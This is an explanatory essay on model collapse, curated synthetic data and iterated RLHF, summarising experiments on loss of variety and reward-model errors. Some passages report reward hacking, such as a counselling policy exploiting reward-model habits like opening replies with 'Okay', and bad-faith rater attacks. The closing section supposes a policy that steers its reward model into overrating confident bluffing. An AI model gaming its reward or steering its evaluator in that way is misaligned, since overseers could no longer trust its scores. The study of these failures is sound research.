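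In their mathematical model, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. They track a bias, meaning any measurable tendency of the outputs, such as the share labelled "nurse". Suppose training never moves this tendency by more than δ from its level in the training data, and δ does not grow as the dataset does. The total drift can then never exceed

((m + k) / m) × δ

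however many rounds follow. If the model labels four in every five new examples, the limit is 5δ.

This guarantee is useless when δ is large. In one test, Taori and Hashimoto used pictures of activities such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 95% even when humans had labelled half of the new pictures, and to 97% when they had labelled only a fifth. In activities where most people were male, the labels drifted towards male.

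They also had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, complete sentences over 13 rounds. They counted quotation marks because repetitive outputs in this test contained many of them. The average number per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with a method close to plain sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation.

Shumailov and colleagues used beam search in their language-model experiment. Beam search systematically favours likely text, which adds to the loss of variety from finite samples, so the experiment probably overstates the loss that plain sampling would cause.

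### Keeping the old data

The main objection to the collapse experiments is that they discard all earlier data after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping the data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new dataset of the same size. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on the original stories plus everything generated since.

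The table gives the error on held-out original stories (cross-entropy, where lower is better) for a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters. The team did not report a tenth round for some conditions.

| What each new model trained on | Model 1 | Model 4 | Model 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories plus all generated ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | – |
| Latest generated stories only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
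| Latest generated stories only, in growing amounts | 1.82 | 2.18 | – |
| Latest generated stories only, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

Error also rose when the team replaced the stories with ever larger generated sets, so the extra data alone does not explain why accumulation helped. Larger models, with up to about 125 million parameters, showed the same pattern over four rounds.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a bound for linear regression, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship with d inputs to T examples per round, with noise of variance σ². If new data replace the old, the expected error after n rounds is

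σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

which grows for ever. If the data accumulate, it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its starting value. The error stays bounded because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, and squaring shrinks its contribution to the error to 1/i².

Variety can shrink even when error stays bounded. In the same study, an image generator trained on accumulated pictures of faces still produced men and women but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. Briesch and colleagues also tested accumulation, and found that variety fell by about 36% over 50 rounds when each addition contained no fresh data or only 1%, and by about 11% when it contained 25%. Their lower temperature may account for some of this loss. Average error would be a poor way to detect the loss,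 because rare content has little effect on an average.

Even a count of rare items can mislead. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained a generator of clothing pictures on small mixtures of real and generated images. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. They had deliberately perturbed some of the recycled images, which scattered the typical bags and pushed other items across the classifier's boundary, so the total number of bags did not reflect the loss.

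Reference data pull the model back towards the original distribution, which old model outputs cannot do. In Hardt's calculation with unlimited data, if reference data make up 10% of every training set and the latest model supplies the rest, the gap between the model and the true distribution shrinks by 10% per round and falls to a tenth of its size in about 22 rounds. Keeping all the old data limits new damage but makes existing damage much slower to repair. If 10% of each round's added data is reference data, the gap after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), so the same improvement takes about ten billion rounds.

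*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, for finite samples in the Gaussian case, any fixed nonzero share of reference data prevents collapse. A share that shrinks slowly towards zero is also enough, though the estimate of the centre converges more slowly as the share falls.

### The dispute over what "model collapse" means

Schaeffer, who had also worked on the accumulation study, and his colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Three concern average error: it rises at all, rises catastrophically, or grows without limit. Four concern the output: variance falls to zero, rare content disappears, distinct kinds of content vanish or blur together, or the model produces content absent from the original data. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

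Because collapse has so many definitions, researchers can accept the same result but disagree about whether it shows collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment counted any increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing. The Gaussian theorem can cause similar confusion. The expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit, but Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes entirely from the curve's centre drifting, not from its spread shrinking to zero.

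They conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely for models pretrained on the web, where old data remain available, but they expect some rare content to disappear and say it is unclear how much. This seems right for pretraining. However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still found no general definition of collapse. When discussing a chatbot's variety, the useful definition is the progressive loss of rare content and then of most variety, which can happen while average error stays low.

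Schaeffer and colleagues' reassurance applies less well to preference training, where developers often give the newest model's outputs special weight, as Meta did for *Llama 2*, and use datasets far smaller than the web. When a model simply imitates unbiased samples of outputs, each answer keeps its share on average and variety is lost by chance, so more data slow the loss. People who choose among outputs, however, may favour the same answers in every round, and collecting more of their choices does not weaken this bias. They may also reject errors that an imitating model would have copied. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering of outputs, as in RLHF, to future work, and their experiments and proof cover neither effect.

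## Loss of variety when people choose among a model's outputs

Some image generators already supply training data that people have selected. Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset for training other models, includes only pictures that users picked this way.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that a model trained repeatedly on people's picks from its own outputs eventually produces only the outputs they like best, if tastes stay fixed and nobody adds outside data.

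### One round of choosing

In round t, a model with distribution p_t produces K independent outputs, and a person picks one. The Luce rule, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to K, gives output x_k a chance of

exp(r(x_k)) / [exp(r(x_1)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

where r is the score that reflects people's tastes. The next model trains only on the picks. With unlimited data and perfect training, it reproduces their distribution exactly:

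p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × H_t(x)

Here H_t(x) is K times the probability that people choose x over K − 1 other outputs sampled at random from the same model. If x is chosen with probability 1/K, then H_t(x) = 1 and the probability of x stays the same. Since H_t(x) can't exceed K, showing people only a few options limits how fast a preferred output's probability can grow.

Take a model that writes in two styles, A and B, each half of the time. People see two answers, and A wins 60% of the comparisons between the styles. If A's share is p, both answers are in style A with probability p², and the styles differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A's share among the picks is therefore

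p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

The gain is largest when the two styles are equally common. It shrinks as B becomes rare, because most people then see two answers in style A and can't choose B. The table shows A's share under this rule and two variants.

| Round | Two options, picks only | Two options, half of the data from the original model | Very many options, picks only |
|---|---|---|---|
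| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 53% | 60% |
| 5 | 74% | 55% | 88% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 98% |
| 20 | 99% | 55% | over 99.9% |

In the first variant, the loss in any single round looks small. But even a mild preference, where B still wins four comparisons out of ten, removes most of B within ten rounds.

### Why the loop stops only when rewards are equal

The general proof compares a person's pick with a random one. Write w for exp(r). A random pick from two options has an average w of (w₁ + w₂)/2. Under the Luce rule, the average is higher by

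(w₁ − w₂)² / [2(w₁ + w₂)]

This is zero only if people like both options equally. Adding up the same squared differences for K options, and averaging over everything the model might produce, gives Ferbach and colleagues' central inequality:

E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) × Var_t[e^r] / e^{r*}

where r* is the highest reward within the first model's reach. The average of e^r thus rises each round by at least a fixed multiple of its variance. In the two-style example, w is 1.5 for A and 1 for B. The inequality guarantees a rise of one third of the variance, and the actual rise is 0.4 times the variance.

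The average can never exceed e^{r*}, so the sum of all these rises is finite. The sum of the variances must then be finite too, so the variances tend to zero. The average can't stall well below e^{r*}, because the share of outputs close to the top reward never falls. Those outputs would keep the variance up, and the average would continue to climb.

The loop removes variety in reward, but outputs with the same reward can still differ from each other. If the first model gives some probability to outputs with exactly the top reward, the loop converges to the first model's distribution over those outputs, with their relative proportions unchanged. Two styles tied for the top reward would therefore both remain. With finite data, though, chance would gradually remove one of them, as it does in loops without selection.

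The proof assumes that everyone's choices follow one fixed reward function, that the reward has an upper limit, and that the first model sometimes produces outputs near that limit. It also assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any distribution, and training that always finds the optimum. Real training meets none of the last three conditions, and people's tastes may drift towards what the model writes. But in real models too, choosing can probably only promote what the model already produces, so if the first version never wrote in the style people would have liked best, the loop can't produce it later.

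### Many options and the link to RLHF

As K grows, the rivals' average settles down and the update becomes simple:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × exp(r(x)) / E_t[exp(r)]

Choosing from many options for t rounds multiplies the original distribution by exp(t × r(x)), up to a constant. The result is the optimal RLHF policy with β = 1/t, so ten rounds have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.1.

A company that fine-tunes a model on the answers its users kept is doing a form of preference optimisation, even though it doesn't train a reward model, compute a penalty or record the rejected outputs. Each further round weakens the implied KL penalty.

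Under the Luce rule, variety falls slowly even with very many options, because a person who sees both styles still often picks B. It falls much faster in pipelines that always keep the top-scoring sample. If a reward model scores A even slightly above B and developers keep the best of four samples, they keep a B sample only when all four are in style B, so B's share falls from 50% to about 6% in one round.

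### Adding reference data

Now suppose that each training set also contains reference data, with λ curated examples for every reference example. If half of the data come from the original even mixture, A's share next round is

½ × 0.5 + ½ × [p + 0.2p(1 − p)]

which stops changing at about 55%. Reference data guarantee a floor here, because B always keeps at least half of its original share. A smaller dose protects less. With 10% reference data, A settles at about 79%.

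Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the reference data, so people's choices continue to have an effect. They also bounded the distance from the reference distribution:

KL(p_t ‖ p_ref) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

This holds only if λ is below 1/(K − 1). With two options, reference data must make up more than half of the training set, and with four options, more than three quarters. The half-and-half example falls just outside this guarantee but still settles close to where it began, so the bound is stricter than necessary. The guarantee also applies when the reference data are old outputs of the first model, but mixing them in then preserves that model's faults along with its variety.

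The team tested the loop with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 pictures, kept 2,500 through simulated choices and retrained the generator. When the simulated chooser favoured aeroplanes, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. The classes also became unequal when the chooser favoured pictures of any class that a classifier could label confidently, because some classes are easier to recognise. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the classes stayed nearly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

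A chatbot could drift for a similar reason. Raters who reward clarity may end up removing a topic or point of view just because it is harder to write about clearly.

### When people want different things

A 60-to-40 result may mean that everyone is slightly inclined towards A. It may also mean that 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied repeated rounds with this second kind of disagreement. Each choice follows one taste with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. With very many options, the update is

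p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × [ q × exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) × exp(r₂(x))/Z₂ ]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). These averages protect the minority. As outputs that suit the second taste become rare, Z₂ falls, so each remaining one gets a bigger boost. People with that taste still make their share of the choices, and they concentrate those choices on the few outputs they like.

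If the two tastes favour clearly different outputs, the model converges to a mixture with weights close to q and 1 − q. The weights can deviate when people who prefer one kind of output also somewhat like the other, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. For a 60-to-40 population with a leakage factor of 0.1 on both sides, their bounds imply that the majority's preferred kind makes up between 56% and 67% of the model's outputs. The proof also requires that outputs outside the two favoured groups lose share in every round. A compromise that both groups of people find acceptable can violate this condition. In simulations with two bell-shaped clusters, the model collapsed onto a compromise when the two ideals were close enough together.

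The protection also depends on how many options people see. Suppose that 60% of people pick A whenever they see it and the other 40% pick B whenever they see it. With pairs, A's new share is again p + 0.2p(1 − p), as if everyone had the same mild preference, so B disappears. With three options B settles at 20%, with four at about 32%, and with very many at 40%. More options help because they make it more likely that people who prefer a rare style will see it. Chatbot companies mostly collect comparisons of two answers, so real disagreement among their users may not preserve minority styles.

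Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment for 25 rounds with choosers who each liked a single class. They measured the spread of outputs over classes by entropy, which is 0 for a single class and 2.30 for ten equal ones. The final entropy was 0.03 with one taste, 1.10 with two equally common tastes and 1.69 with five. Uneven mixtures of tastes lost more variety than the theorem suggests. When 30% of the choices followed the minority taste, the minority's class almost vanished and the entropy was only 0.04, whereas a 70-to-30 mixture of two classes would have had about 0.61.

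They also ran 30 rounds with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model. In each round the model wrote 500 continuations, an automatic judge of either helpfulness or safety chose among them, and the model trained on the winners. With either judge alone, the model improved on that judge's criterion and got worse on the other. With both judges used equally often, it did reasonably well on both criteria, and the share of distinct word pairs in its text was about 0.60, compared with 0.47–0.49 with a single judge. This is one of the few tests of repeated curation on a language model, but the model was small and no people took part.

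### Models that train on each other's outputs

Developers often train on text or pictures from other companies' models, so feedback on one model can affect another's training data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two models that repeatedly train on a mix of real data, raw outputs and curated outputs, some of them from the other model. Under smoothness conditions, both models converge if real data make up a large enough share of each training set. Even then, adding more curated data can make a model worse by its own users' standards.

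Suppose a caption writer trains on captions that users picked, which improves its captions by one unit on the quality users care about but makes them worse on a second quality. An image generator trains on the captions, and its pictures influence the next captions. If the damage to the second quality affects the pictures in a way that lowers the first quality by 1.5 units, the net change in the first quality is −0.5. Zhang and colleagues give a worked example of this kind. With their numbers, repeated retraining would move the models away from the balance point analysed in the example, because errors in one direction grow by a factor of about 1.6 per round. With other numbers, the loop can settle and training on users' picks can still lower the quality users care about.

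Their image experiment is better evidence. One generator's users liked warm colours and the other's liked cool ones, and half of each training set was real. The team ran the loop until both models had stopped changing, then compared it with a version in which the warm-colour model received 2,000 more curated pictures per round. The extra pictures raised that model's score when at most 30% of its generated data came from the other model, and lowered it when the share was higher. Part of this is unsurprising, since many of the extra pictures then came from a model whose users liked the opposite colours. The result still gives developers a reason to check whose preferences shaped the data they take from other sources.

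### Choices made in bad faith

A competitor might also pay people to pick answers that real users dislike. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extended Ferbach and colleagues' inequality to this case. Honest choices still raise the average reward in proportion to its variance, but malicious choices add a term proportional to the covariance between the real reward and the attackers' reward. If attackers tend to favour what users dislike, this term is negative and can outweigh the gain from honest choices.

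In the two-style example, a small share of attackers may be enough to reverse the loop. If a fraction φ of people always picks B, A wins only 0.6 × (1 − φ) of the mixed comparisons. Once φ exceeds one sixth, A wins less than half and the loop removes the style that real users prefer. Careless raters do less harm. If a random 20% of choices are reversed, A still wins 56%, so the loop still moves toward A, but more slowly.

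Wei and Zhang simulated repeated rounds on CIFAR-10, with users who ranked the ten classes in a fixed order. They let an attacker reverse the preferences in 20% of the comparisons, chosen to do the most damage. The generator then produced mostly pictures from the least popular classes. When the reversals were random, results varied a lot between runs, but in the run they describe in detail, the generator still produced a fair number of pictures from the most popular classes.

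Adding real pictures moved the generator's output back towards the original class proportions but not towards what users wanted. Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. Reference data can preserve variety under attack, but they contain no information about current users' preferences.

### Where trained language models lose variety

Evidence from larger language models mostly comes from a single training run, so it shows how much variety one run can remove but not whether the losses add up over several rounds. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. For every prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

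The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. RL-Zero, a group of six versions, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows each stage's effect on variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
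|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss therefore came before any training on preferences. The Think model had been fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this narrow source explains its steep early drop. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety from a broader set of examples, then lost much of it again in DPO. Because the two versions used different data at several stages, and one was built on the other, the comparison can't show exactly how much each cause contributed. It does show that a developer who attributes all the sameness to human raters may be overlooking losses from earlier training.

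Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety was among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% on maths and below 10% on one coding test. RL-Zero scored high for variety, but its versions solved only 50–61% of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

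For stories, the number of effectively different outputs among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an automatic judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This is possible because a judge that sees only one story from each model can't detect repeated plots. People who rate a chatbot's answers have the same limitation.

Here too, the result depends on the measure of variety. In the Think model's stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A team that counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training had made the stories more diverse.

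### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) attributes the part of the loss of variety that preference training causes to the KL penalty, because when the penalty's weight β is low, the optimal policy almost always gives the answer that the majority prefers.

It may seem odd to blame a penalty whose purpose is to restrain the policy. The trouble is that it does two jobs with one setting:

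KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is high when the policy produces text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Lowering β lets the policy depart further from the reference model, which developers want, but it also reduces the reward for variety. The majority therefore dominates because the penalty is weak, not because there is a penalty.

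Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight. Training maximises

expected reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

and the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y)/α)

Ordinary RLHF is the special case α = β. A developer can now keep β at 0.1, so that the reference model has little influence, and raise α to make the policy more varied. If the reference model uses both styles equally, α = 0.1 turns the 60-to-40 preference into 98 to 2, α = 0.2 into 88 to 12, and α = 1 leaves it at 60 to 40. Raising α to 2 overshoots, giving 55 to 45, which is more even than people's preferences.

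The usual way to get more varied text from a finished model is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each next token separately. Slocum and colleagues compared this with their method, Soft Preference Learning, in single training runs using Mistral-7B, an open language model, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model kept giving the doctor the same name. At a temperature of 1.4 its stories varied more, but some broke down into non-words. Soft Preference Learning with α at twice β increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage, because it adjusts the probabilities of whole answers and so keeps the answers in the same order of probability, while a high temperature can let one bad token ruin an answer.

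More variety can make answers worse, even when the text remains fluent. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in this dataset, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. A policy that faithfully reproduced the disagreement would give poor answers about as often as careless raters pick them. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with α between β and 1.

They did not test repeated rounds, but their formula suggests what would happen if each round used the latest policy as its reference model, the reward stayed the same, and training reached the optimum. With α = β, the gap between the styles would widen without limit. With α larger than β, each round would carry over only a fraction β/α of the existing log-odds, so the gap would level off. For the 60-to-40 preference and β = 0.1, the odds between the styles would settle at about 58 to 1 with α = 0.2, and at about 61 to 39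 with α = 1. An entropy weight that looks adequate after one round can therefore produce a model that uses one style almost exclusively after many rounds.

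## Whether retraining the reward model corrects early errors or entrenches them

The calculations so far mostly hold the reward fixed from round to round. In iterated RLHF, however, developers retrain the reward model on new ratings. This gives them a chance to correct its early mistakes, unless exposure bias keeps raters from seeing the answers it scored wrongly.

Suppose a chatbot can answer in two styles. Raters approve of style A 60% of the time and of style B 70% of the time. The developers have used A for so long that they know its approval rate, but B is new and has only three ratings. The chance that at most one of the three is an approval is

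0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² ≈ 22%

B's measured approval rate is then 0% or 33%. A system that always serves the current leader will never serve B again, so B gets no more ratings and its estimate stays wrong. Further ratings only make the estimate for A more precise. Unlucky ratings can also eliminate B later. If the system drops B as soon as B's running average falls below 60%, it eventually loses the better style in about 57% of runs.

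Overestimates don't last. If B were worse than A but happened to get three approvals, the system would serve B and collect more ratings, which would show that B is worse. But the system never serves an output it underestimates, so it collects no ratings that could correct the mistake.

A chatbot's loop is less rigid than this, because the policy usually still gives B some probability and ratings of similar answers give the reward model some information about B. But training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining corrects these errors if new ratings lower those scores faster than the policy finds other overrated answers.

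### Evidence that retraining corrects errors

Wolf and colleagues tested this in a simulation small enough to repeat many times. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. In each of four rounds, this larger model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They ran each variant with eight random seeds, except one that had four.

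In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy moved far enough from the SFT model, and it turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap between predicted and true reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant.

Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. It also gave the model more data, with 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000. When the team drew a sample of constant size from all rounds, the results were only slightly better than with the latest comparisons alone. So the advantage of using all the comparisons probably comes more from the amount of data than from including earlier rounds.

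The team also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest one. This was no better than using the latest model alone when the reward models were small, but with the larger ones, both methods did almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the SFT model in every round was the most robust choice. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Its entropy had fallen, so its outputs offered little variety to learn from. Starting from a point between the previous round's starting policy and its finished one helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Better ratings can therefore correct the reward model without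 repairing the policy.

These experiments suggest that retraining can correct early errors under favourable conditions. The same large model supplied the labels and measured success, so the experiments cannot show what happens when raters are wrong. In every round, the distributions of predicted and true rewards also diverged again once the policy moved well beyond the answers in the training data. Wolf and colleagues add that the process is not guaranteed to converge, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy.

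### Why a policy may outrun its reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the usual training method ignores half of the loop. A change in the policy affects its reward in two ways. The new answers get different scores from the current reward model, and they also become training data that change the next reward model. Write θ for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's, and φ*(θ) for the values that φ takes after retraining on the policy's outputs. If J(θ, φ) is the usual objective, predicted reward minus the KL penalty, the full gradient is

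dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

Ordinary RLHF uses only the first part, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second part the parameter-steering gradient. They prove that a policy trained on both parts would in effect maximise a different reward:

effective reward(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

I(x, y) describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if answer y counted slightly more in its training. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that would most raise the average score of the policy's outputs. The added term is positive if training on y would make the next reward model score the policy's outputs more highly.

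The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so the team simplified it to the answer's effect on its own score. For a reward model trained to match a true value U, the correction is then proportional to

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

where ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training can move the score. Suppose the correction is half of the error. An answer with a score of 2.0 and a true value of 1.2 has an effective reward of 1.6. Another with a score of 1.5 and a true value of 1.8 has an effective reward of 1.65, and now ranks first. Gauthier and colleagues call training with such a correction foresighted policy optimisation (FPO).

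Without the correction, they say, the loop can suffer "alignment collapse", in which the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates and retraining on those answers makes the problem worse. They describe two versions. In one, retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. In the other, retraining fixes an error, but by then the policy has moved on to answers that nobody has rated yet. The second version does not entrench the original error, and a developer would see it as a series of different faults.

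They also prove that in one simplified model an early error never goes away. An output y is a list of numbers, the reward model scores it as w · y, and people's true liking U(y) has a single peak. In each round, the policy picks the output with the best score after a cost for large values, which is y = w/β. The reward model then learns from people's rating of that output:

new w = [1 − λ + (η/β) × (U(y) − w · y)] × w

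η is the learning rate and λ is a small decay. The bracket is a single number, so each update changes the length of w but not its direction. The policy can only move along the line that the first reward model happened to point along, and under the proof's conditions it settles beyond the best point on that line. Keeping old ratings would not help, because all the old outputs lie on the same line. As with style B, every rating is accurate, but the better alternatives never get rated. The proof depends on a policy that never varies its output and a reward model too simple to represent a peak.

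A simulation with a small neural network as the reward model relaxed both conditions somewhat. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy produced five new outputs with slight variation, and the network trained on the 50 most recent outputs. The policy at first approached the outputs people liked best, then drifted away. With a correction calculated from the true values, it reached those outputs.

### The experiment with Llama

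Gauthier and colleagues also tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short candidate answers to one prompt. The standard method kept the candidate with the highest predicted reward, and FPO kept the one with the highest corrected reward. A frozen copy of the original model acted as the rater and compared the kept answer with one it wrote itself. The reward model trained on that comparison, and the policy trained to imitate the kept answer.

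One version of FPO used the rater's opinion of all eight candidates to calculate the correction. The other lacked this information and estimated each error from how much the latest update had changed the reward model's scores. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
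|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the rater's opinions against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| FPO without them against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| FPO with them against FPO without them | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

The version that reached 63% had information the standard method lacked, because it consulted the rater about eight candidates per round, while the standard method got one comparison. A fair test of foresight would give both methods the same number of judgments. The rater also preferred whichever answer the original model assigned the higher probability, so its judgments may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to that model.

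A developer could use only the version without the rater's opinions, and the evidence for it is weak. It won on 30% of all the questions and lost on 25%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method had only one training run, so the difference could come from chance in training. In this version's favour, the estimated errors had the same sign as the real ones about 93% of the time.

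Some of the wins may reflect caution more than knowledge. The judge's instructions penalised confident false statements, and in several of the published examples the first version of FPO said that it could not provide information. It did so even for a question that standard RLHF correctly answered with "the United Arab Emirates". The team also compared the trained policies only with one another, not with the original model, so the experiment doesn't show that standard RLHF made this model worse, as alignment collapse would.

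### Which differences could explain the opposite findings

The two teams studied loops that differ in almost every respect.

| | Wolf and colleagues, best variant | Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 70 or 160 million parameters, trained afresh each round | Two layers of 32 units, updated continuously | Only the last layer of a language model, updated continuously |
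| Ratings it trains on | All so far | The latest 50 | Each one once |
| New ratings per round | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Policy starts from | The SFT model | The latest policy | The latest policy |
| Labels come from | A 7-billion-parameter model | Exact true values | A frozen 1-billion-parameter model |

The reward model's capacity probably explains much of the collapse. When Gauthier and colleagues widened the network's layers from 32 units to 256, the collapse largely disappeared. A reward model that is too small has to trade accuracy on some outputs for accuracy on others, so new ratings may correct one error and bring back another.

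How many past outputs are kept for retraining also matters. With the small network, keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help, but keeping all of them let the policy approach the optimum. Each round added five outputs, so the latest 500 covered only the last 100 rounds. By then the policy may have moved far from where it began, and the reward model could forget what it had learned there.

Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that policy restarts also matter, though Gauthier and colleagues did not test them. Of Wolf and colleagues' variants, the one without restarts is the most similar to the collapsing loops, and it was the one that failed to recover. With restarts, even reward models trained only on the latest comparisons led to better policies than the first round had. Neither team isolated the effect of collecting many ratings before each update, though a policy that is updated after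 every few ratings gives the reward model less time to catch up.

Label accuracy does not explain the disagreement, because the loop collapsed even though the small network learned from perfect labels. Accurate ratings are not enough, but they are still necessary, because if raters prefer answers with made-up links, as Anthropic's crowdworkers often did, a large reward model trained on all past data will learn that preference more reliably than a small one.

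The findings are therefore compatible. Each week, Anthropic pooled its data and retrained the policy from the same starting model, which resembled the conditions under which Wolf and colleagues saw errors corrected. A product that updates its latest policy every few hours and discards old ratings would be closer to the conditions for collapse.

Even under favourable conditions, a reward model has many errors that a policy can exploit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The predicted reward kept rising, but the score on a separate test of counselling peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

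Baldo and colleagues then listed the habits that the policy had exploited, supplemented the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 that penalised those habits, and retrained the reward model. A new policy trained against it went through the same rise and fall, mostly by exploiting different habits. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it did not predict the second fall.

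This looks like the chase that Gauthier and colleagues describe, in a much larger model. It is a weaker test of iterated RLHF because the new labels did not come from people. The preferred answer in each new pair showed none of the listed habits and had scored highly under the old reward model, so any error missing from the list passed into the new data. Fresh human ratings might have caught more errors.

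### Whether a foresighted policy would correct the reward model or steer it

FPO would help with style B if the developers knew its true value. B is underrated, so the correction would raise its effective reward, the policy would use it more, and raters would find they like it. But developers who knew B's true value would not need the ratings. The version of FPO that works without this knowledge uses recent changes in the reward model's scores instead. If nobody rates B, its score hardly changes, and B gets little or no bonus.

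For overrated answers, however, FPO lowers the effective reward, so the policy avoids them and raters see fewer of them. The policy improves, but the reward model's error remains, and a later policy trained without the correction could still exploit it.

A more serious worry is that the full foresighted objective is the score the next reward model will give, not true quality. Gauthier and colleagues note that outputs receive a bonus if they push the reward model towards overestimating them. Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish justified confidence from bluffing. A policy could answer easy questions in a confident tone, get honest approval, and so train the reward model to score confidence highly. Its confident wrong answers to hard questions would then score well too. The policy would have steered its reward even though every rating of the easy answers was accurate.

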